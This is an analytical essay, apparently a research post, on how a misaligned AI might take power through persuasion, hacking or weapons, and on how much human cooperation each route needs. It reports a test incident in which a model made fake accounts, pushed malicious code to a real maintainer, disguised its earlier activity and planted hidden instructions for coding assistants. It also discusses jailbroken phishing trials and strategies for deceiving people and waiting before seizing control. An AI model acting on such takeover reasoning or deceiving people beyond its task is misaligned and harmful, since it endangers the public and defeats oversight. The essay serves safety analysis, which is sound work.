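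Most hacking relies on mistakes in software or in how people set it up, which somebody can usually correct. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These flaws are in the mathematics itself, so fixing them means moving to cryptography based on different mathematics.

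The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The "post-quantum" standards published by NIST, the American standards agency, rely on different principles and aren't affected. The weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the branch of mathematics behind most of those standards. The companies had already told the US government, and they are withholding their methods. They now plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

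Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them. An AI that could break it might read a government's communications, impersonate a software supplier, or even forge a military order, as U3 does in Clymer's story. Nothing in the announcement suggests that any AI can do this now. But it shows that AI can find weaknesses in a defence that almost everyone relies on, so the threshold for a cyber-led takeover could drop suddenly.

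The developers found the weaknesses before releasing the models, which is partly reassuring because it gave defenders a head start. But that head start depends on the model revealing what it finds, and a misaligned AI would have an obvious reason to hide it.

### Why knowing how to make a weapon isn't having one

For biological and chemical weapons, the public assessments mostly concern the first level. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

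That distinction matters for a takeover because societies already have some vaccines, treatments and tests for known diseases. An AI that wanted to overwhelm a society would have a much better chance with a disease that society had never seen.

Anthropic offers the public a version of its model with strong biological and cyber safeguards, and reserves a less restricted version for approved organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) continues this arrangement. Such safeguards mainly defend against human misuse. They protect less against a misaligned model, which already has the relevant knowledge and might act from inside the company.

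Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reported in October that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not last if someone trained the models further.

An AI with all the necessary knowledge would still have to build the weapon. The basic physics of the atomic bomb has been public for decades, but the nuclear material remains very hard to get. Biological work needs less equipment, but it still needs supplies, a laboratory and people with practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions, because experiments fail for reasons that manuals don't cover. Suppliers or colleagues may also notice something odd.

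An AI would need people to do this work, or robots good enough to replace them. So controlled trials, in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with or without AI help, are more informative than written exams, because someone can answer every question about a procedure correctly and still be unable to carry it out.

Hacking has no such gap between knowledge and possession, because an AI that knows how to break into a system can write the program and run it. Persuasion is similar, since an AI that has thought of a good argument can send it. Weapons will therefore probably be the last of the three to reach the second level, at least if the AI has to make them.

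An AI could instead take control of existing weapons, some of which need little human input. For decades, naval guns have been able to shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Some drones used in the war in Ukraine can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts them off from their pilots.

However, this kind of autonomy covers only a small part of fighting a war. People still decide when to use these weapons, and they also transport, load and repair them. To turn the weapons on their owners, an AI would have to hack them, forge orders or persuade someone to put it in charge. The weapons-led route might therefore open early, but only if hacking or persuasion had advanced far enough to give an AI control of the weapons.

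### The distance to power

For none of the routes is there good evidence that AI has reached the third level.

| Route | AI helps a person | AI acts alone | The action is enough for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-led | Yes, campaigns already use chatbots | Yes, in a single conversation, but untested over years with a powerful person | Not shown, since allies must act and stay loyal |
| Cyber-led | Yes, including most of the tactical work in a real espionage campaign | Yes, on a simulated network without active defenders, but not shown over months | Not shown, since control of computers must become control of people |
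| Weapons-led | Probably, for known biological and chemical weapons | Not shown, since making or maintaining weapons takes people or capable robots | Not shown, since killing people is not the same as ruling them |

Hacking shows how far apart the second and third levels can be. In 2021, a criminal group at about the minimum HACCA standard attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attack was very disruptive but gave the criminals no power over the United States. Leading states have far more hackers than that group, and none has taken over a rival by hacking alone.

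The paper that defined HACCAs warns of a loss of control in which escaped agents form a self-sustaining population that people find extremely hard to remove, though it describes this as unlikely with early versions. It also warns that an attack might accidentally affect systems connected to nuclear weapons and start a crisis between states. Either could be catastrophic without putting an AI in charge. The paper adds that a world full of hackable robots would give software much more physical reach, which would bring hacking closer to the third level even if AI became no better at hacking.

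The order of the routes could therefore change between levels. AI is much better at acting alone in persuasion and hacking than in weapons work. But an AI that somehow obtained a devastating weapon, and could survive using it, might be closer to power than one that had broken into a million computers, because it could immediately force governments to choose between surrender and destruction.

### Barnes's case for persuasion

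*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) gives the most detailed argument that persuasion could come first. Barnes, who later founded METR, considered whether highly persuasive AI might arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, meaning AI that can make plans involving different kinds of activity over several months. Such planning ability might let AI do 90 per cent of a chief executive's job. Once AI can plan like this, she argued, manipulation is just one of the tools it could use to gain power.

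Her case has four main premises:

1. Persuasion can be a short task. Developers can train a model on conversations that last minutes or hours. Even if they reward it for what the listener thinks several days later, this is a much easier learning problem than acting in the world for days or years.
2. Feedback is plentiful. Companies can test different advertisements against each other, or pay people to talk to a model and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations.
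3. There are skilled humans to imitate. Barnes guessed that persuading most people largely comes down to standard tactics, rhetorical flourishes, and faking empathy or membership of the right group. Models should find these easier than long, careful and consistent arguments.
4. Many organisations would pay for it. Digital advertising was worth roughly $400 billion in 2020, and Barnes put worldwide spending on propaganda at perhaps tens of billions a year. The entertainment industry also had reasons to develop attractive, lifelike characters.

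If these premises hold and strategic planning takes several more years to develop, persuasive AI could change society before any AI can plan a takeover.

Barnes put the chance of "highly competent persuasion" arriving that early at 15 per cent. By her definition, an AI has this ability if a person who talks to it for as long as they like has an even chance of trusting it above other sources for at least the next few days, despite knowing that it is an AI and may be lying.

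She gave 30 per cent to each of two milder possibilities. One was a companion that influences someone's opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would. The other was an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user also trusts it on questions they can't check. She described all these numbers as "very made-up".

Barnes also gave many reasons for doubt. People have probably evolved some resistance to manipulation. MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research programme, achieved little, although Barnes suspected that it was badly run. Faked photographs have been around for a long time without causing much harm. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

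She also saw a weakness in the feedback premise. People might not really believe what they say straight after a conversation, or act on it a month later. Some beliefs mainly signal loyalty to a group, so changing what people profess may be easy but have few consequences.

One reader replied that Barnes had set the threshold for danger too high. The reader argued that AI would be dangerous even without captivating chatbots if it made ordinary propaganda twice as effective and censorship a hundred times cheaper. That danger exists at the first level, where AI helps people who already want to control what others think.

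Barnes estimated that the threat from persuasion was "maybe 10x smaller" than that from standard alignment failure. This figure is for persuasion as a problem separate from misalignment, for example if governments or ideological movements used AI to entrench their beliefs. It doesn't compare the likelihood of persuasion-led takeovers with that of other kinds. She suggested that about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion, and that almost all would involve some deception.

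Suppose, for illustration, that alignment failure had a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. The separate persuasion problem would then have about a 1 per cent chance of doing so, and large-scale persuasion would play a part in 2.5 of the 10 percentage points from alignment failure. Even in those cases persuasion might not be the decisive step, so neither number is the probability of a persuasion-led takeover.

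### How the argument looks in 2026

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the premises about training fairly well. Barnes's doubt about short conversations now looks weaker, at least for people who agree to have one, but her doubt about lasting change looks stronger because most of the effect faded.

Imitating skilled humans may have mattered less than she expected, since no human could have taught the AI to write so much so fast.

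The commercial premise is true, but it favours persuasion less than it seemed to in 2021, when Barnes could point to marketing and companions as leading uses of language models. By November 2026, Anthropic was promoting its newest model for coding, finance and science, and reported that it had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Companies are paying for models that can work independently for long periods, an ability closely related to the one Barnes expected to arrive late.

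This makes a gap of several years much less likely. GPT-6 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for more than 42 hours, making and testing hypotheses and building its own tools. This is still far from running a company for months, and everything in the test happened on computers, so the work doesn't meet Barnes's definition of strategic planning. But an AI that can pursue one goal for two days is much more capable than one that can persuade people but only do short tasks.

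Barnes's second premise applies even better to hacking. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while a persuader has to wait for people's responses, which may be misleading. A developer can also test hacking automatically, without paying anyone $20 an hour. Laboratory work on weapons provides much worse feedback than either, because experiments are slow and use up materials. If fast, cheap and reliable feedback were all that mattered, we should expect AI to master hacking first, then persuasion, and weapons last.

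Another difficulty is that the persuasion Barnes expected to come early, such as changing a stranger's opinion in ten minutes, would probably not be enough for a takeover. Becoming a minister's indispensable adviser might be enough, but that is a longer task. The AI might have to remember for years what it had said to whom, avoid getting caught, and pick the right moment to mislead. This seems to require the long-range planning that she expected to come later.

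One important exception is that an ordinary assistant could earn people's trust simply by being useful, without any plan, and a later, misaligned version could then exploit that trust. Short-task persuasion and commercial demand would have built the trust before any AI was capable of strategy.

### Three possible orders

The case for the cyber route opening first is that AI's recent record is most impressive in hacking. AI can attack a fairly secure network by itself, its hacking abilities have been doubling every few months, and hacking needs nobody's consent. Hacking could also give a misaligned AI things it would need on any route, such as freedom from its developer, computing power and money.

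But this argument supports hacking as the first useful step much more strongly than as the first route to power. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, so better AI doesn't automatically bring a successful attack closer.

Persuasion could come first because some of the people who already consult AI run governments and companies. An AI with such a person's trust wouldn't have to work out how to turn computers or weapons into authority, because that person would already have it. If the third level is what matters, this advantage could outweigh hacking's lead at the second. Persuasion's weak point is still that the person might not stay loyal to the AI.

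A third possibility is that the routes open at about the same time, once AI is generally capable. The best evidence comes from hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. The same improvements would help an AI manage a long deception or plan laboratory work. It might then choose whichever route the circumstances favoured, or combine them, as U3 does.

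Persuasion fits this pattern less well, because it depends partly on whether developers choose to train and prompt for it. The obstacles outside the model would not all disappear together either, since greater intelligence alone would not give an AI a laboratory or get a president to read its messages.

The third order therefore seems most plausible for the digital parts of all three routes. On present evidence, hacking will probably be the first route to produce an AI that can operate for months against human opposition. It is much harder to predict which route will first be enough for an AI to take power, because that depends heavily on how much authority, trust and machinery people have given AI by then.

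### What evidence would decide between them

For hacking, the most useful test would put AI against defenders who are trying to remove it, over weeks rather than hours. AISI says it is developing simulated networks with active defences. If models that easily beat Zero Energy were quickly caught and expelled from these networks, the case that the cyber route opens first would be much weaker. If they kept their access, and could also pay for and run their own copies, they would be close to meeting the HACCA standard.

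Experiments on persuasion would have to last months and measure whether people act against their own interests. Researchers could, for instance, give managers an AI adviser in a realistic business simulation, let it earn their trust, and then have it recommend something that would hurt them, while other sources of information remained available. If the managers usually noticed, that would be evidence against persuasion being the first route to open. If they followed the advice even after a colleague objected, that would be much stronger evidence for it than a ten-minute chat can provide.

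For weapons, the most important thing to measure is how many skilled people an AI project still needs. Better scores on biology exams would be weak evidence that this number had fallen. It would be stronger evidence if novices became able to complete difficult but harmless laboratory work with AI help, or if laboratories ran for long periods with hardly any staff. A government could also open this route without any scientific advance by letting AI command its weapons.

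To find out whether the routes open together, researchers could run all these tests on each new model and see whether the scores rise at the same time. A model that was much better than its predecessors at hacking but no better at long-term persuasion would be evidence against a common cause. If one general improvement raised all these capabilities at once, there might be little time between the first route opening and the last.

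## How much human cooperation each route needs

On any route, an AI needs some people to help it, or at least to stay out of its way. The number needed can differ enormously between taking power, holding it, and keeping power stations, chip plants and computers working afterwards. For example, a small team might be able to build a weapon but couldn't run a national electricity grid.

### What the helpers think they are doing

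80,000 Hours says an AI might get human help by paying people, promising them wealth or power, persuading or deceiving them, or blackmailing or threatening them. Sorting helpers by what they know and why they cooperate is useful for comparing the routes, because those two factors determine what would make a helper stop.

- Knowing allies understand that they are helping an AI gain power. They can improvise and keep secrets, but they can also change their minds or sell the secret.
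- Paid helpers who don't know the purpose do what looks like an ordinary job. They carry on as long as the money arrives and nothing seems wrong.
- Deceived officials use real authority on the AI's behalf because they believe something false. A single leak could open all their eyes on the same day.
- Coerced people know what they are doing and would rather not do it. They may work badly, and they will stop once they think the threat has gone.
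- People who merely fail to object do nothing for the AI, but its plan would collapse if enough of them got in the way.

An AI that is good at hacking could steal enough money to pay many people to cooperate. Hackers once stole $624 million from Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency platform, and according to 80,000 Hours nobody noticed for six days. That sum would pay more than 12,000 people $50,000 each for a year.

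### Counting the people in three stories

Published scenarios rarely include staff numbers, so the counts here are rough guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

In Sotala's story about Google, the AI needs a few dozen executives to act on its advice without understanding its aims. It also needs the company's employees, well over 100,000 of them, to keep doing their jobs, and governments and armies around the world to leave the company alone so that it stays dominant. Nearly all of these people only have to not object. The economy is intact at the end, so people keep running power stations because it is their job.

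Amodei's scenario stops once AI agents control much of the internet, so estimating how much human cooperation it needs requires assuming what happens next. Suppose the AI threatens to cut off the electricity of any country that disobeys. Hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2016, so governments would have some reason to believe the threat. The AI might have seized the computers without any knowing allies, though perhaps by tricking people into giving it access. To rule, it needs ministers to give in, and civil servants and police to carry out the ministers' orders. It also needs engineers to keep the grid running, because its own computers use the electricity it is threatening to cut off. It could spare the regions where its data centres are, but that would reveal their locations.

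In Clymer's story, U3 needs to deceive perhaps a few hundred laboratory workers and one ship's crew. Once it has released the pathogens, it relies mostly on coercion, and the survivors do the work that its robots can't. If people outnumber robots by a million to one, U3 has only several thousand robots worldwide.

| Scenario | To win power | To hold it | To keep the machines running |
|---|---|---|---|
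| Persuasion-led: Google's adviser | Dozens of deceived executives, and over 100,000 employees doing their normal jobs | Millions of officials, soldiers and police who don't object | Tens of millions of workers, who carry on as before |
| Cyber-led: a threat to the grid | Perhaps nobody who knows the purpose, then thousands of coerced officials | Hundreds of thousands of civil servants and police, under threat | Tens of millions of workers, under threat |
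| Weapons-led: U3 | Hundreds of paid laboratory staff, and a deceived ship's crew | Governments that surrender, and the people who enforce their orders | Tens of millions of survivors, and several thousand robots |

The hacking and weapons routes need almost no human cooperation for the first hostile step, but they need some for almost everything after it. The routes differ much less in the last column, because a computer needs electricity and spare parts however its controller came to power.

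The number of people needed to keep the AI running depends on how long it has to run. A few hundred technicians might keep one large data centre and its own power station going for months. Over ten years the AI would have to replace its chips, which takes a whole industry. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, employs more than 80,000 people and relies on suppliers all over the world.

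### The check that automation could remove

Rulers have always depended on other people, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could end this. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to keep the economy going. They can all refuse orders, and some do. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

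Usurpers have never needed everyone's cooperation. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 took only a few battalions, which stopped other forces from intervening. A battalion has between a few hundred and about a thousand soldiers, so a few thousand people carried out these coups.

Plotters often keep others from resisting by making success look inevitable. In one of the report's scenarios, officers hack an AI system that most of the military uses for advice, then use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers need very few allies, because each soldier who might have resisted believes that the others won't.

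Advanced AI could make even those few thousand people unnecessary. Robots and drones that fully replaced soldiers could take orders from one person, and AI could do the work of civil servants who might resign or talk to a journalist. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. After the coup, the new ruler could also replace the people who had supported it.

The report acknowledges that all this requires AI far beyond what exists today. It estimates that an AI company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person, but only if the AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does. It also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, though the low price would help a usurper only if the robots could do the work.

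### When the AI acts for itself

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mainly about humans seizing power, but most of their argument also applies to an AI that wants power for itself. Like a dictator, it would need force, administration and production, and the same machines could provide them. It would also depend on the economy more than a dictator does, because it would need electricity and chips.

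A human usurper has to make AI systems obey one person, either by openly demanding loyalty or by secretly tampering with their training. A misaligned AI could skip this if copies of itself ran the robots and shared its goals. But copies with different instructions might work against each other, and a rival company's AI would have no obvious reason to join in.

The AI's main disadvantage is that it holds no office. A president can order the army to buy robots and insist that they follow presidential orders. An AI would have to persuade such an official to give that order, hack the robots later, or wait for a human to automate the army for other reasons.

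Forethought describes one way an AI could benefit from waiting. If the plotters in a coup rely on AI that only pretends to share their aims, they might succeed for a while and then lose power to it. By then they would already have done the hardest part for the AI, which is getting rid of everyone who could have refused an order.

The number of people a cyber-led takeover needs depends on how much other people have automated. An AI that hacked a present-day army would get computers and some weapons but very few troops. If robots had replaced most of the soldiers, and many of those robots shared a software flaw, the AI could gain an army by hacking them.

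### How far robots have come

Robots are now doing real factory work, at least in trials. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning what a robot sees and is told into movements. Humanoid robots using it worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed. They succeeded 96 per cent of the time. However, a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the success rate covered, how long they took or how fast the line was moving.

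If 96 per cent is the success rate for each bracket, a robot would get through 50 of them without a mistake only about 13 per cent of the time (0.96⁵⁰). That is manageable in a factory, where a person can fix the mistakes, but an all-robot workforce would have to notice and correct its own.

General-purpose language models can also control robots, with very uneven results. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including all ten at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model could reliably walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in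 the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

A separate simulated contest showed a similar gap between understanding a task and doing it. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading general models did better than specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but worse than a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

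The gap may close quickly. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), GPT Astra used a library of ready-made movements and a memory for places to control a real humanoid robot, which tidied a kitchen it had never seen. Robots also beat another test within months. Its designer says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected that putting a key in a lock or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch.

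He also explains that developers train the robot's model on recordings of someone operating the robot by remote control through a task hundreds of times. So for now, people have to teach the machines that might replace them. This wouldn't delay a misaligned AI for long, because companies already pay people to do this training for commercial reasons.

An AI might not have to build its own robots. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot or internet-connected device, although they still respond slowly and may be less reliable than conventional control systems.

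None of these results comes close to the work that would matter most after a takeover, such as replacing a failed transformer in a storm or finding out why a chip plant has started making faulty chips. The AI would also need enough robots. If half the jobs at TSMC are desk work that AI could do without a body, and a robot working around the clock replaces about four people, the company would still need roughly 10,000 robots as capable as its staff, more than U3 has worldwide.

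### Killing the workforce too soon

An AI that killed everyone before robots could take over their work would lose the labour that keeps it running. In Bostrom's story, everybody dies at once. If that happened today, most power stations would probably stop within days or weeks because nobody would be delivering fuel, repairing faults or balancing supply with demand, and the AI would lose its electricity.

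The AI might survive longer than this suggests. Some computers could run on solar panels and batteries, and people would leave behind an enormous stock of chips, vehicles and spare parts. If a tenth of its remaining computers failed each year and it couldn't replace any, half would still be working after about six and a half years.

In that time, the AI's robots would have to become able to repair and build other robots faster than they wore out. A fleet that lost 10 per cent of its robots a year and built 15 per cent would double in about 14 years, but it would slowly disappear if those rates were reversed. Before it attacked, the AI would therefore need a small industrial base that could grow without people, rather than a machine for every human worker. Nobody has built such a base yet.

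A careful AI would therefore have a strong reason to wait, and to keep people healthy and the economy growing in the meantime. This offers some protection, but not against an AI that overestimates what its robots can do, fears that a rival will act first, or has a goal that doesn't require it to survive. An attack by such an AI would fail as a takeover but could still kill most of humanity.

The other option is to spare most of the workforce and threaten it, as U3 does. The survivors would have some bargaining power until robots could replace them, because they could strike, sabotage equipment or work slowly. They would probably have less than forced labourers had in the past, since an AI could watch every worker all the time.

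### Does needing supporters make persuasion safe?

Persuasion depends on people who can say no, which gives some protection, since an adviser that nobody listens to has no power. But a refusal only stops the AI if it can't find somebody else. In Sotala's story, an employee who went against the AI's advice would probably be replaced by someone more agreeable. If the AI also advised on promotions, it could gradually fill the company with people who trusted it.

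Supporters can also recruit. As a hypothetical example, if ten people recruited an average of 1.5 others each, and those recruits did the same, the group would reach about 1,700 after ten rounds. If the average were 0.8, the group would stop growing at about 50. There is little evidence about which is more realistic. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues are mildly reassuring, because people whom an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory hardly spread it.

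Rapid recruitment is dangerous for a secret plot. If one in every thousand people approached went to the authorities, the chance of recruiting 1,700 people without being reported would be about 18 per cent (0.999¹⁷⁰⁰). At one in a hundred, the chance would be practically zero.

A movement that publicly argues for giving an excellent AI adviser more say in government has no secret for its members to report, and it may look more respectable as it grows. The need for many supporters therefore protects well against a conspiracy but much less well against a popular cause.

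The AI might not need those supporters for long. Some of them might run the army, the civil service or the electricity grid, and could decide to automate the work done there. The AI could argue, perhaps truthfully, that robots were cheaper or that a rival country was already buying them, without having to convince anyone that it should rule.

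## Deceiving people as a step in cyberattacks and weapons plots

An AI that never tries to win supporters may still have to deceive a few people. Every security system lets some people in. Employees have passwords, volunteers approve changes to shared software, and laboratory managers sign for deliveries. An attacker who deceives one of them doesn't have to break through the security system itself. Deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access, information or help is called social engineering.

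Deceiving people can be easier than breaking through technical barriers. A company can fix a software flaw on every machine, but it can't make its staff immune to deception in the same way. People are busy, like to be helpful, and often have to open files from strangers as part of their jobs. An attacker can also approach many of them and needs to deceive only one. If each of 500 employees had a 1 per cent chance of falling for a message, and their chances were independent, at least one would fall for it about 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

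### How much hacking depends on deceit

The best-known figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. According to the security company Mimecast, the report found a "human element" in 62 per cent of breaches, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. This category includes much more than trickery. In the 2025 edition, according to DomainTools, its largest component was the abuse of passwords and other credentials, at 32 per cent. "Social actions" such as phishing came to 23 per cent and errors to 14 per cent, with some overlap. In the 2026 edition, social engineering as a pattern accounted for only 16 per cent of breaches.

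Attackers may also be relying less on deceit and more on purely technical methods. Verizon (2026) reported that software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years, and were the starting point for 31 per cent of breaches. These figures predate the models of 2026, which are far better at hacking. An AI attempting a cyber-led takeover might therefore need to deceive people less often than human criminals do.

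Language models are well suited to the kind of deception that still works best. Verizon found that fake text messages and voice calls succeeded 40 per cent more often than phishing emails, which people have learned to distrust. A text or call can turn into a conversation, and an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

Controlled trials show that AI can write effective phishing emails. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers, and 54 per cent clicked on a link in messages that an AI had researched and written by itself. Emails by human experts did equally well, while generic phishing emails had a click rate of 12 per cent. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a trial with 108 older volunteers, who were each sent one to three emails written by chatbots whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. About 11 per cent of the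 volunteers fell for one. AI wrote all the emails in that trial, so we can't tell whether a human would have done better. Clicking on a link is also a small mistake that a well-defended organisation should be able to survive.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI turned to social engineering without anyone telling it to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, so these were not the versions available to the public.

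Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* that AISI had barred certain hacking methods. But AISI says it had not specifically told the models to avoid social engineering or the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task.

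After its first attempts failed, one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, found that a server in the simulated network sometimes contacted GitHub, a real website where programmers share code. Its plan was to get malicious code into a real project there for the server to download. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target gets from someone else.

The obstacle was the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Mythos 5 researched the maintainers, submitted its code, and used fake accounts to press for approval. When somebody challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5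 was still arguing when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, and the run ended.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5, so the 19 are not independent events. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

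AISI explains the deception as a by-product of the model trying to finish its assigned task. None of this was an attempt to take power, but it is still relevant to takeover because an AI with a much more dangerous goal could also turn to deception after running out of technical options.

The refusal is mildly encouraging, because persuasive skill probably helps much less when the target can check the claim without relying on the speaker. In Hackenburg's experiments, the models that beat champion debaters were addressing willing listeners on policy questions with no agreed answer. The maintainer only had to decide whether the code was safe, and could inspect it to find out. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

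However, AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. An attacker can also try somebody less careful, although repeated attempts would leave evidence and one maintainer could warn the others.

### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the test. If it sincerely and reasonably believed this, the incident would be much less worrying. AISI had said in August that its evidence on this was mixed.

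AISI published its follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in October. The researchers recreated the situation just before the model submitted its code, with simulated replies in place of the real internet. The model relied on a summary of its earlier work, as AI agents often do on long tasks. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

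With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

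Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

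Anthropic, quoted by Deutscher, suggests a slightly different explanation. The model may have had a kind of "momentum", in which its notes and previous actions implied that somebody had already approved its approach. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, which fits either explanation. Deciding between them would require information about the model's training that AISI doesn't have.

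The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the July behaviour was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 and 7 per cent. The other four models did so in 1 per cent or less.

Both ends of this range are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were much better at recognising a test of their alignment. When Mythos 5 did not attack, it mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account, which suggests that it would attack more often if attacking were easier.

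### The Binance theft

Human criminals already combine deceit and hacking on a much larger scale. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account of how they did it.

In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone claiming to be a project director at a nonexistent company invited him to several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. The attackers then asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

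On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start emptying the wallets. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Probably very little of this needed AI. The only AI in Binance's account, as Constantin summarises it, is the company's own tool, and people could have carried out the other steps without AI. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI has made deceit more powerful, but better evidence of what patient deceit can already achieve against a rich company that expects attacks. An AI could presumably conduct such interviews with hundreds of engineers at once, although nothing in this case shows that it would be as convincing.

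Deceiving a person and attacking a machine can overlap when the machine is an AI assistant with legitimate access, such as Binance's AI tool. An attacker might mislead the assistant, much as they would an employee, instead of breaking it. Mythos 5 also tried this in July, by planting hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants to follow. As companies give such assistants more authority, some social engineering may target them instead of people.

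### Where a weapons plot has to pass through people

A hacker can sometimes avoid people entirely by finding a flaw in the software. Someone making a weapon is much less likely to manage this, because the physical things they need have owners, sellers and guards.

Some suppliers ask what a buyer wants equipment and materials for before they agree to sell. A plotter might use a respectable-looking front company, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did before its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground. Laboratory staff must also believe that their work has a harmless purpose, as they do in Clymer's story. This lie is harder to maintain than a single false purchase order, because skilled people understand much of what they are doing and talk to one another about it. Dividing the work into small pieces would hide the purpose better, but it would also slow the project and make mistakes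 harder to notice.

For weapons that already exist, the main targets of deception are custodians and the chain of command. Custodians control access to dangerous material, often under rules that require two people to act together. Deceiving both is harder than deceiving one, though less so if they rely on the same false document or computer screen. Members of a chain of command are trained to obey valid orders quickly, which is why a forged order is dangerous in Clymer's story.

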